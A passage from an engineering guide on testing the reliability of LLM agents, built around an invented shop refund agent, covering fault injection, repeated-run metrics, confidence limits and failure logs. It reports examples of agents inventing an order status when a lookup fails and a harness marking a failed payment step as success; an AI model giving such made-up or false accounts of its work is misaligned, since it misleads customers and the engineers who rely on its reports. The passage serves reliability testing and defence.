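The agent's behaviour also depended on the framework. In one, which makes a new plan after every round, the agent switched to another tool after 68% of disrupted calls. In the other two, it stopped using tools and gave an answer anyway after 44% and 49% of disrupted calls. Iannillo and colleagues think a framework's error handling may matter more than the size of the model, but they call the evidence suggestive. One of the two differences between frameworks barely reached statistical significance, and the other did not.

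These results come from two models in one family, tested with mostly permanent faults and judged by a language model. The effect also varied by task. Scores fell by 19% for unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, and by 97% for a task that needed live data about games. Refunds are closer to the second task, because a model has to look up the customer's order.

### What other experiments found

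*ReliabilityBench* is earlier and smaller. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks and injected faults into roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls. The benchmark compares ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and using tools, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67%).

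Gupta takes this as evidence that the simpler design is more robust. But a standard test comparing the two proportions gives a z-score of about 1.5, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. If the designs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Gupta's ranking of faults is uncertain for the same reason. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate limits.

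In a more recent and more detailed study, Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran nine models from 2026 on each task, both without faults and with four kinds of fault. Each fault was either explicit (an error message) or implicit (a wrong value in a valid format), and either transient or permanent. An agent could recover by retrying, taking another route, or stopping when the task had become impossible.

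When the prompt warned of possible tool failures, the models' average recovery rates were as follows. The two figures for implicit faults come from subtracting the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit fault | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit fault | 28% | 18% |

The warning helped a lot in some cases. With explicit transient faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks under the standard prompt and 75.5% with the warning, close to its 77% without faults. The warning helped much less with permanent faults, but it is easy to add, so the shop should probably try it.

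Agents were particularly bad at knowing when to stop. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 50% of explicit permanent faults when another tool could do the same job. It recovered from only 14% when there was no alternative and the right response was to stop and report the problem. The 14% figure is more relevant to the refund agent, which has no substitute for its one payment company.

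The figures for implicit faults may overstate how well agents would handle them in live use. Zhu and colleagues deliberately used wrong values that common sense could detect, such as a negative price or an item listed as available with no stock. An agent would have no such clue if a £24 kettle were listed at £42.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models had a smaller advantage in recovery than in ordinary tasks. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in normal task success but only 5 in recovery. This is consistent with Iannillo and colleagues' result, but the six models differ in much besides size, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

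AgentChaos tested faults in the model's replies across five agent systems and four models. The share of tasks completed on the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points, though this maximum doesn't show the effect of a typical fault. Truncated and empty replies did more harm than some faults that looked more severe, because they passed through the system without raising an error. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose, with an accuracy of 4.3%.

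These recovery rates don't measure how often an agent would repeat an action that had already worked. In *ReliabilityBench*, a timeout means the tool never ran. Zhu and colleagues' software also returns its prepared error instead of running the tool. A retry is therefore harmless in both, and both can count it as a success, so the refund agent could do very well on either and still pay customers twice.

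### Why some tests find collapse and others find little effect

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports a much more reassuring result than the MCP-Injector experiment. When its researchers injected faults with a probability of 20%, most models stayed near the maximum score for fault robustness. The paper defines that score as:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without faults, and Acc_fault is the share it completes with them. A score of 1 means the faults caused no loss. Putting Iannillo and colleagues' average task scores into the same formula gives 3.23 / 8.08, or 0.40. The two results might differ because of the length or type of the faults, or how the researchers scored the runs.

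The persistence of the faults is the most convincing explanation. If each call fails independently with a probability of 20%, three attempts in a row will all fail only 0.8% of the time, so an agent that retries will nearly always succeed. In the MCP-Injector experiment, most runs had a permanent fault at the first tool call, and that fault affected every later call to every tool, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help. Of the 1,905 faults that the injector caused, 99.5% were permanent.

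Permanent errors and permanent silences made up about 73% of the fault mix. If every run with one of those faults had scored zero and every other run had kept the normal average of 8.08, the overall average would have been about 2.2. The actual average was somewhat higher, at 3.23. Much of the drop in the average score may therefore reflect tasks that no agent could have completed properly without working tools.

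Only nine of the experiment's faults were transient or intermittent, too few to test this explanation. Zhu and colleagues used the same tasks and models for temporary and permanent faults, so their results allow a direct comparison. Average recovery from explicit faults fell from 81% when the faults were temporary to 38% when they were permanent.

The type of fault doesn't explain this difference well, although it generally has a large effect, as the results for implicit faults show. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, which agents usually handle better, and only 19% were wrong values or other faults without an error message. If type were the main cause, their agents should have coped fairly well.

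Scoring probably accounts for some of the difference. The cap in the formula hides cases where an agent happens to do better with faults than without them, which pushes averages up slightly. Iannillo and colleagues' judge could give zero to an honest report of a broken tool, which pushes their average down. But the judge also gave credit for answers from memory. When Iannillo and colleagues removed credit for fulfilling a task without suitable use of tools, the fall in the task-fulfilment score grew from 58% to 63%.

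The experiments also used different models and tasks, so persistence may not be the whole explanation. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with the same end-state check, and change only how long the fault lasts. The shop can do this with its two versions of the payment test. It should report the two results separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many runs of each version the engineers included.

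### Load and long runs

Some faults appear only when the system is busy. Suppose a sale brings the shop ten times its usual requests, and the payment company starts refusing calls above its limit. If the agent retries each refused call three times, it will send up to four times as many calls when the service is least able to handle them. A load test should therefore increase the number of simultaneous runs and limit the capacity of the simulated services at the same time.

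AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running such load tests and fault-injection experiments at least once a month. It also recommends written criteria for each scenario, including how much degradation is acceptable and how quickly the system should recover. Its suggested faults are throttling (limits on the rate of calls), exhausted capacity and network delays.

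A long-run test keeps the agent working for days at a normal rate to find problems that build up slowly, such as expired logins, a growing queue of unfinished cases, or records that become too long for the model's input. A tool fault can make records too long much sooner. In one run with repeated retries, Iannillo and colleagues' agent made 52 tool calls and used about 108,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

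### Containing the test

A test that deliberately breaks an agent's tools can cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations of its models had reached real organisations. Such evaluations are riskier than a test of refunds, but any agent with real access can act on real systems if an engineer gets a setting wrong.

Fault injection adds its own risk because agents often try something else when a tool fails. Across the three frameworks in the MCP-Injector experiment, agents called a different tool after 57% of disrupted calls. If the shop simulated only its payment service, the refund agent might respond to a failed payment by messaging a real customer. The engineers should therefore simulate all four tools, including those they don't plan to disrupt.

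The test environment should hold no live passwords or payment keys, so that a mistaken call can't move money. Its network should block every outside address that the test doesn't need, and software outside the agent should enforce the block. Engineers should check that these barriers are in place before the first run and again after any change to the environment.

The injector needs limits too. Iannillo and colleagues made the harmless pass-through setting the default in MCP-Injector, marked injected responses so that people reading the logs can tell them from real faults, and restricted their instructions to testing before deployment. For the refund agent, the shop should also cap the number of runs and tool calls, and assign a named person who can stop the test to watch it. Afterwards, that person should check the real payment records and outgoing messages for anything that came from the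 test.

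## Repeating runs and reading the results

The refund agent might pay twice in one run of the dropped-response test but not in the next, so the engineers have to repeat the test many times and work out what they can infer about live use from the number of failures.

### From average success to pass^k

Gupta points out that several well-known agent benchmarks report success rates from a single run per task under ideal conditions. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, for work such as customer service. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, suits a programmer who can generate several versions of some code, test them and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit a shop issuing refunds, because every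 run moves money.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. A second agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%, the average of 100% and 17% (0.8^8). The second agent's failures are all in one half of the tasks, so engineers have a better chance of finding out what those tasks have in common.

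For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally difficult. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on average and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would be about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks far more reliably than others.

To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

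pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

They then average the result over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Newer models still give inconsistent results across runs. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks in which they must make exactly the right changes to a product's data. Kimi-K3, the best model on average, completed 88% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 59% all three times. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83% and 58%. So on at least a quarter of the tasks, a single run of either model could have passed or failed by chance.

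The choice of measure also affects comparisons. According to *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), scores on another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, spanned 44 percentage points when all five attempts had to succeed, but only 7 when one success was enough. A company that chose an agent by its best attempt could miss most of that difference.

### Measuring more than success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, uses repeated runs to measure several other properties. The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had checked. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of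 each task, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble real typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small errors.

Four of the study's measures are especially useful to a team like the shop's. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's score is:

(2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

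Prompt robustness is the success rate with reworded instructions divided by the rate with the original ones, capped at 1.

Calibration compares an agent's confidence with its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by confidence, averaged the gaps between confidence and actual success, and subtracted that average from 1.

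Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would give 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

The table compares an older, smaller model with a newer one on the 26 airline tasks. The figures come from two pages of the researchers' public dashboard, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

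| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 20.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.329 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.411 |
| Overall reliability score | 0.81 | 0.70 |

These figures fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. For example, 60.3% is 47 successes in 78 runs, which would be three runs of each of the 26 tasks. If each task was run three times, the consistency scores imply that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. The scores are similar because Claude 3 Haiku failed all three runs on at least 16 tasks. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

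A small number of runs also inflates the consistency score. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with three runs it scores 0.33 on average, because all three sometimes end the same way by luck. Scores from different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint of the study calculated consistency, so older figures may be wrong.

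### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low in all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. They were less consistent on GAIA's open-ended tasks. Princeton HAL's *Agent*, the dashboard's page on GPT-5.5, gives a combined consistency score of 0.61 for GAIA and 0.84 for τ-bench. That score also covers the order of actions and the use of resources such as time and money.

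When the instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that this is because τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. The refund agent, with four tools, is more like τ-bench in this respect. GPT-5.2's score of 0.872 means its accuracy fell from about 60% to 53%, though with only 26 tasks, part of that drop could be chance. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score mainly reflects its low accuracy before the rewording.

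Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but earlier models were poorly calibrated. GPT-5.2's score in the table means its confidence differed from its success rate by about 27 percentage points on average. The study's appendix describes all the models as severely overconfident on τ-bench, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models.

Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, ignoring an agent's least confident answers usually raised accuracy no more than ignoring answers at random, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The shop therefore shouldn't use its agent's stated confidence to choose which refunds staff will review, unless its own tests show that the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones.

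The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also an error the shop cares about. Newer models broke the rules less often overall. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

### Whether better models would make these measures unnecessary

The study's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. One objection is that more capable models will eventually solve the problem without separate measures of reliability. An agent that completes every task is also consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence every time.

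Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. *E-Bench* supports the first point, since the best model tested averaged 74%. They also argue that two agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 97% of requests. If nearly all its failures involve orders with several items, the shop can send those orders to staff, but no such rule will help if the failures occur at random.

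This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but the main finding is less certain. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's confidence, which the researchers designed to be independent of the success rate. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.70 while failing about four tasks in five, so the score isn't the probability that an agent will do its job. Newer models can improve on that score by at most 0.30, while accuracy had much more room to rise, which may explain part of the gap between the two trends.

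The researchers list other limitations. They used only two benchmarks, one harness for each, and a language model to judge safety. Other teams might reasonably choose different measures. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects the output, to zero where they could. This removes a major source of variation, so an agent run at a higher temperature might be less consistent than the results suggest.

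### From a count to a rate

The invented refund agent goes through 300 test runs, each with a lost response, and pays twice in 12 of them. The observed rate is 4%, much lower than the one in five assumed in earlier examples. Another 300 runs would probably give a somewhat different count, so the engineers calculate a 95% confidence interval using the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions. The interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

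Live traffic also produces about 300 lost responses a month, so the shop should expect about 12 double payments, with a plausible range of 7 to 21. The shop allows at most six wrong payments a month from all causes. Even the low end exceeds that limit, so the engineers don't need a more precise estimate before they repair the fault.

After the repair, they repeat the test and find no double payments in 300 runs. If the rate were still 4%, the chance of this would be about 1 in 200,000, so the repair almost certainly helped. But the result doesn't show that the rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, they look for the rate p at which 300 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

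(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The answer is just under 1%, or about three double payments a month. For n clean runs, it is approximately 3/n. The table shows how many clean runs the shop would need for various limits, at 95% confidence.

| The rate is below | Clean runs needed | Double payments a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.03 |

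149 clean runs would have been enough to show that lost responses alone wouldn't exceed the budget of six. But the shop allows this fault only half of that budget, so it needs the 1% limit, which requires 299 clean runs.

A single failure makes the test much longer. With one double payment, the engineers would need 473 runs to support the 1% limit. They should decide in advance how many runs to make and how many failures to accept, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good may be stopping on a lucky streak.

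The calculation must also leave out runs from before the repair, since they tested a different version. A repair can itself create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that most statistical models of improving software assume repairs work, and that this assumption isn't safe for critical systems. So the engineers should also rerun the ordinary refund tests, in case the new code blocks refunds that customers are owed.

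### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes the 300 runs are independent, meaning that one result provides no information about another beyond the overall rate. This is often untrue when engineers repeat a small set of tasks. Suppose they write 30 customer requests and run each ten times. If each request always leads to the same result, the last nine runs of each add no information, and the test contains only 30 independent results. No failures among 30 would only support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate.

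Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. Running 300 different requests once each usually gives a better estimate of a rate than running 30 requests ten times each. But engineers have to repeat the same request to measure consistency or pass^k. The shop could use a large set of varied requests for its limits and repeat a smaller set to find where the agent's behaviour changes from run to run.

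The test must also resemble live use because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, engineers have no general way to convert a result from one environment to another. The refund test drops only one response, so no number of clean runs would make the 1% limit cover an outage that also stops the agent from looking up the payment. The limit also applies only to the agent version and mix of requests the engineers tested.

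### Errors by graders and flawed tasks

Grading errors can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose a language model judging refunds catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 2% of the correct ones. If 1% of refunds are really wrong, the judge will flag about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. Extra runs would make the 2.9% estimate more precise without correcting it. Engineers can estimate both kinds of error by checking a sample of runs by hand, as long as the sample includes runs that the judge passed.

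Missed failures make a clean result less informative. If engineers check the payment records too early and miss half of the double payments, 300 clean runs provide only as much evidence as about 150 runs with a check that misses none. The upper limit on the double-payment rate then rises from 1% to 2%. Engineers can test the check by adding known double payments to the simulated records and counting how many it finds.

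Faults in the tasks have a similar effect. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 have known problems, which include wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous instructions, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*. GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting had a success rate of 51.6% on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks, according to its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The model must therefore have scored about 34% on the other 24.

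Some of those 24 tasks may also have been harder, so the flaws may not explain the whole difference. The flaws also affected the model's calibration score, which was 0.68 on the full set and 0.81 on the sound tasks. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Repeated runs can help find such tasks. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with zero or low success. A task that an agent always fails may be too hard for it, or the task may have no correct answer under the rules. The shop should read these tasks before changing the agent.

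### Failures too rare to test for

The table of clean runs shows how quickly testing becomes impractical. To show with 95% confidence that the rare £20,000 failure from the earlier example happens less than once in 60,000 requests, the shop would need about 180,000 clean runs, equal to three months of live traffic. That rate would still allow up to one such failure a month. Showing that it happens less than once a year would take more than two million clean runs.

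Littlewood and Strigini studied the same problem in systems such as aircraft controls, for which the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what an observer with no earlier evidence should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

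t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total hours of testing required.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can draw stronger conclusions from a test. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the reliability goal is far beyond the length of the test, nearly all the confidence comes from that prior trust. They consider whether a sound development process, experience with similar products or mathematical proof could justify it, and find that none is enough. The case for strong prior trust is even weaker for an LLM agent, because it has a shorter record than most conventional software and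 its model can change every few months.

The same limit applies to finding and fixing faults. Littlewood and Strigini estimated the average time to the next failure for one command and control system as engineers repaired its faults. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while this estimate grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults usually take longer to find and bring smaller gains when fixed.

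Littlewood and Strigini doubt that stress tests can get round this problem for software by making failures more frequent, because engineers can't usually identify a single stress that makes all failures more likely. For a bridge, by contrast, surviving a load heavier than any it will carry is good evidence that it will survive normal use. They regard software stress testing mainly as a way to find faults. The refund test can do more because it concerns one known condition, and the shop knows how often that condition arises. It can't show how likely failures with other causes are.

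*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The refund shop could similarly guard against the £20,000 failure with simple software outside the agent that stops all refunds once their total reaches a set amount. Engineers could test that rule far more thoroughly than they could test the agent.

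## Turning a finding into a fail-safe, an alarm and a regression test

The dropped-response test produced 12 double payments in 300 runs. The team now has to find out why the agent paid twice and choose a change that stops it. They also need an alarm that goes off if the failure comes back, and a regression test to repeat after every later change to the agent. Many teams seem to stall at this stage.

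### Where teams get stuck

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in organisations from startups to Fortune 500 companies (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

The interviews revealed two main obstacles. Some results were too vague to act on. A tester called one chatbot patronising, and the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies. Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause, because the prompt, the model or the document search could each have produced a low score. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the customer's documents supported only half the product's answers. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score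 would lead them to withdraw the product.

The study interviewed only 19 people, recruited partly through professional networks, and relied on their own accounts of what they did. It also covered language-model products in general, and nine of the interviewees worked on answering questions or summarising text. Agents often have more parts, so their failures are probably harder to trace, but those failures can be less ambiguous because it is easier to establish that an agent paid twice for one kettle than that its tone was patronising.

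Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding during design how to respond to each failure, keeping a shared record, and changing one thing at a time. They drew this advice from the more successful teams and didn't test it separately.

### Reproducing and ranking the failure

An engineer first reproduces the failure under recorded conditions. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, the engineer repeats the test enough times to measure a failure rate to compare with the rate after a repair. If the failure never recurs, the team keeps the case open and saves the trace, because one real double payment shows that the failure is possible.

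The team then ranks its findings by severity and exposure, which can change first impressions. In another invented test, engineers write 200 change-of-mind requests in two wordings each, and in four pairs the agent's decision differs between the wordings. At least one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 1% of the 400 runs failed. At 4,800 such requests a month, the shop should expect at least 48 wrong decisions, compared with 12 double payments. Four pairs give only a rough estimate, but some of the wrong decisions will be payments to customers who aren't owed them, so the finding belongs near the top of the list.

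### Finding the cause

The cause of a failure may lie in the model, the prompt, the harness, a tool, a permission or the work of the people around the agent. Asking what allowed the mistake to reach a customer is usually more useful than concluding that the model made a mistake, because the shop can't retrain the model and every model makes some mistakes.

Suppose the order lookup is down and, in 30 of 200 runs, the agent invents an order status, such as a delivery last Tuesday. The traces show that the harness gave the model an empty result instead of an error. The prompt also contains an instruction to always give an order's status. The engineers first change only the harness, so that it returns "order system unavailable", and the count falls to 4 in 200. They then restore the old harness and remove that instruction from the prompt. This time the count is 24 in 200, which is close enough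 to 30 for chance to explain the difference. The empty result is therefore the main cause. If neither change had helped, the engineers would have tried both together.

Each comparison needs enough runs. If an agent fails 15% of the time, ten runs will contain no failures about one time in five, so a change that does nothing could easily look like a fix.

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, a system that automates much of this search. Its four language-model agents examine failed runs, connect each step to the code or prompt behind it, and propose repairs. HarnessFix groups similar failures before it changes anything, because a single failure may be an accident.

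In one example, an agent has to request a payment through a simulated app but leaves out a required email address. The app rejects the request, but the harness catches the error and marks the step as a success. The rule for ending the task relies on that mark, so the run finishes with no payment request. HarnessFix's repair plan exposes the error and prevents the agent from finishing until there is evidence that the payment request exists.

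To measure the accuracy of these diagnoses, three people labelled 80 failed runs. HarnessFix found the responsible step in 85% of them, compared with 55% when it had only the raw traces. An engineer should still confirm the cause by experiment. HarnessFix also looks only for flaws in the harness, which Chen and colleagues define to include prompts, so its diagnoses can't show how many failures a better model would avoid.

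### Choosing a control

Once the team knows the cause, it should choose the first of these controls that still lets the agent do its job:

1. **Remove the ability.** If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, the agent can't send money to a stranger.
2. **Make the action reversible.** If the shop holds each refund for an hour before sending it, staff can cancel a wrong one.
3. **Check before acting.** Software outside the model compares the refund with the original payment and blocks any excess.
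4. **Detect the failure afterwards.** A daily comparison of orders and payments finds double refunds after the money has gone.
5. **Instruct the model.** A sentence in the prompt tells the agent to look up a payment before repeating it.

Controls lower on the list generally depend on more things going right. If the agent lacks an ability, it can't misuse it. A delay lets someone cancel even a mistake nobody foresaw, provided they notice it in time, whereas a check stops only the mistakes its author thought of. Detection comes after the money has gone out, so the shop still has to recover it. An instruction relies on the same model that made the mistake. The order of the second and third controls is debatable, because an hour's delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the waiting refunds.

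In a related argument from principle, Pan, Hong and Xie say teams should write operating rules for an agent as they would for a junior employee, then turn those rules into permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

Controls in ordinary software are also easier to test. A scripted test can confirm that the harness looks up the payment after a timeout. To show that an instruction keeps double payments below 1%, the shop would need 299 runs without a double payment, and another 299 whenever it changed the model.

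Chen and colleagues' results somewhat support putting instructions last. They compared HarnessFix with a version that could change only prompts. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, and the table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Prompt changes only | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant work) | 43.3% | 50.6% | 61.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 45.3% | 48.3% | 57.3% |
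| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 36.7% | 37.4% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified (command-line work) | 17.6% | 18.6% | 26.5% |

Prompt changes alone achieved about 40% of the full gain on GAIA but only 11% on AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the comparison doesn't rank the other four kinds of control. Some tests were also small, such as Terminal-Bench, where the gain amounts to about three more tasks out of 34.

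Instructions can still help. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a warning about tool failures helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 recover from many temporary errors. An instruction is easy to write and can go live within minutes, so it makes a good stopgap while engineers build a stronger safeguard.

### Choosing a signal and writing the test

Any control can stop working, so the team also chooses a signal that would reveal the failure in live use. The signal shouldn't depend on the control. For double refunds, the signal is two refunds for one order in the payment company's records, because the agent's own records may be wrong.

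Counting how often the control runs also helps show whether it still works. If an average day has ten lost responses, the harness should make about ten extra payment lookups a day. A day with no extra lookups probably means the lookup has stopped running, even if no customer has received two refunds yet.

The regression test recreates the original fault and checks the end state. Engineers should run it on the unrepaired agent first, since a test that the old version passes can't show that the repair worked. At the old failure rate of 4%, they need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one double payment. The same number of runs will usually catch the fault if a later change brings it back at its old rate. They need the 299 runs only to support the stricter 1% limit.

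The engineers also rerun the ordinary refund tests, and HarnessFix has a similar safeguard. It tries repairs on a separate set of tasks and rejects any that don't help enough or cause too many new failures. When Chen and colleagues removed this step, the final scores were 2 to 6 percentage points lower.

### The failure log

Engineers keep all this information in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a log that tracks each failure until its repair is shown to work. SAI Global's *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), a US military handbook on the subject, covers reporting, analysis, verification, corrective action and close-out, and provides for a failure review board.

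During the Apollo programme, contractors at first used their own procedures and sent NASA computer tapes that were never up to date, according to *Apollo Experience Report* (Adams, 1974). Without a central record, some reported failures got lost. NASA and its contractors then set up central areas where staff tracked every failure against a schedule.

NASA also widened the log from "failures" to "problems", because contractors had not been reporting dented tanks or contamination, which didn't count as failures. The shop has similar cases, such as a run in which the agent opens another customer's order but still refunds the right amount.

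Apollo's rules required a documented correction before anyone could close a problem, and people who hadn't made the correction had to review it. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2000) recommends the same independent review, to keep the closing process objective. On a small team, a colleague who didn't write the correction could review it.

A complete entry for the invented double refund might look like this:

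| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and date | No. 14, opened 2 March |
| Failure | Customer receives two refunds for one order |
| Source | Dropped-response test, 12 of 300 runs, agent version 3.1 |
| How to reproduce it | Forward the first refund call to the simulated payment service, then discard the response |
| Severity | Critical |
| Exposure | 300 lost responses a month, so about 12 double payments; the limit is 3 |
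| Cause | The harness records every timeout as "refund not made", and the model sometimes repeats the call |
| Temporary measure | Staff handle every refund that times out, about ten a day |
| Permanent control | The harness looks up the payment after a timeout and gives any repeat call the same reference, so the payment company can recognise a duplicate; staff take the case if the lookup fails |
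| Signal | Two payments for one order in the payment company's records |
| Regression test | A scripted test after every code change; 74 dropped-response runs after every change of model or prompt |
| Owner and reviewer | A named payments engineer; a named colleague who didn't write the repair |
| Conditions for closing | No double payments in 300 new test runs; no new failures in ordinary refund tests; no double payments in the first 300 live timeouts after release |
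| Status | First two conditions met; live check under way |

The closing conditions prevent the owner from declaring success as soon as the code is ready. The regression test stays in use after the entry closes because, while a corrected spacecraft part usually stays corrected, a new model can respond differently to the same error.

### Four findings from the refund agent

The same method gives these results for four invented findings:

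| Finding | Cause | Control | Signal | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund after a lost response | The harness treats every timeout as an unpaid refund | Look up the payment before any repeat call | Two payments for one order | Discard the first refund response; pass if there is exactly one payment |
| Invented order status when the lookup is down | The harness gives the model an empty result instead of an error | The harness writes the status into messages itself, using the lookup result; if there is none, it sends a fixed apology and passes the case to staff | A message stating an order status in a run with no successful lookup | Keep the lookup down for the whole run; pass if the agent states no status, pays nothing and leaves a case with staff |
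| Different decision for a reworded request | The prompt leaves the model to interpret the returns policy | The model extracts the facts, and fixed code applies the policy | Staff disagree with the decision in a random sample of runs | Run 200 pairs of requests; pass if every decision matches the policy |
| Endless retry loop | The harness sets no limit on repeat calls | Stop after a fixed number of attempts and pass the case to staff | An unusual number of refund calls in one run | Keep the payment service down; pass if the agent stays within the limit and leaves one open case |

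After the engineers fixed the error message, the agent still invented a status in 4 of 200 runs. If the harness writes the status message instead of the model, the agent cannot invent a status.

Decisions can vary by chance, so the engineers should also repeat the original request. If its decision changes as often as the reworded request's, the wording isn't the cause. Fixed code helps in either case because it always gives the same decision for the same facts, although the model may still extract the wrong facts.

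A single run stuck in the retry loop may do little harm beyond delaying a reply. But many runs will loop at once during an outage, so the team should rank the finding by their combined effect.

### When to accept a risk

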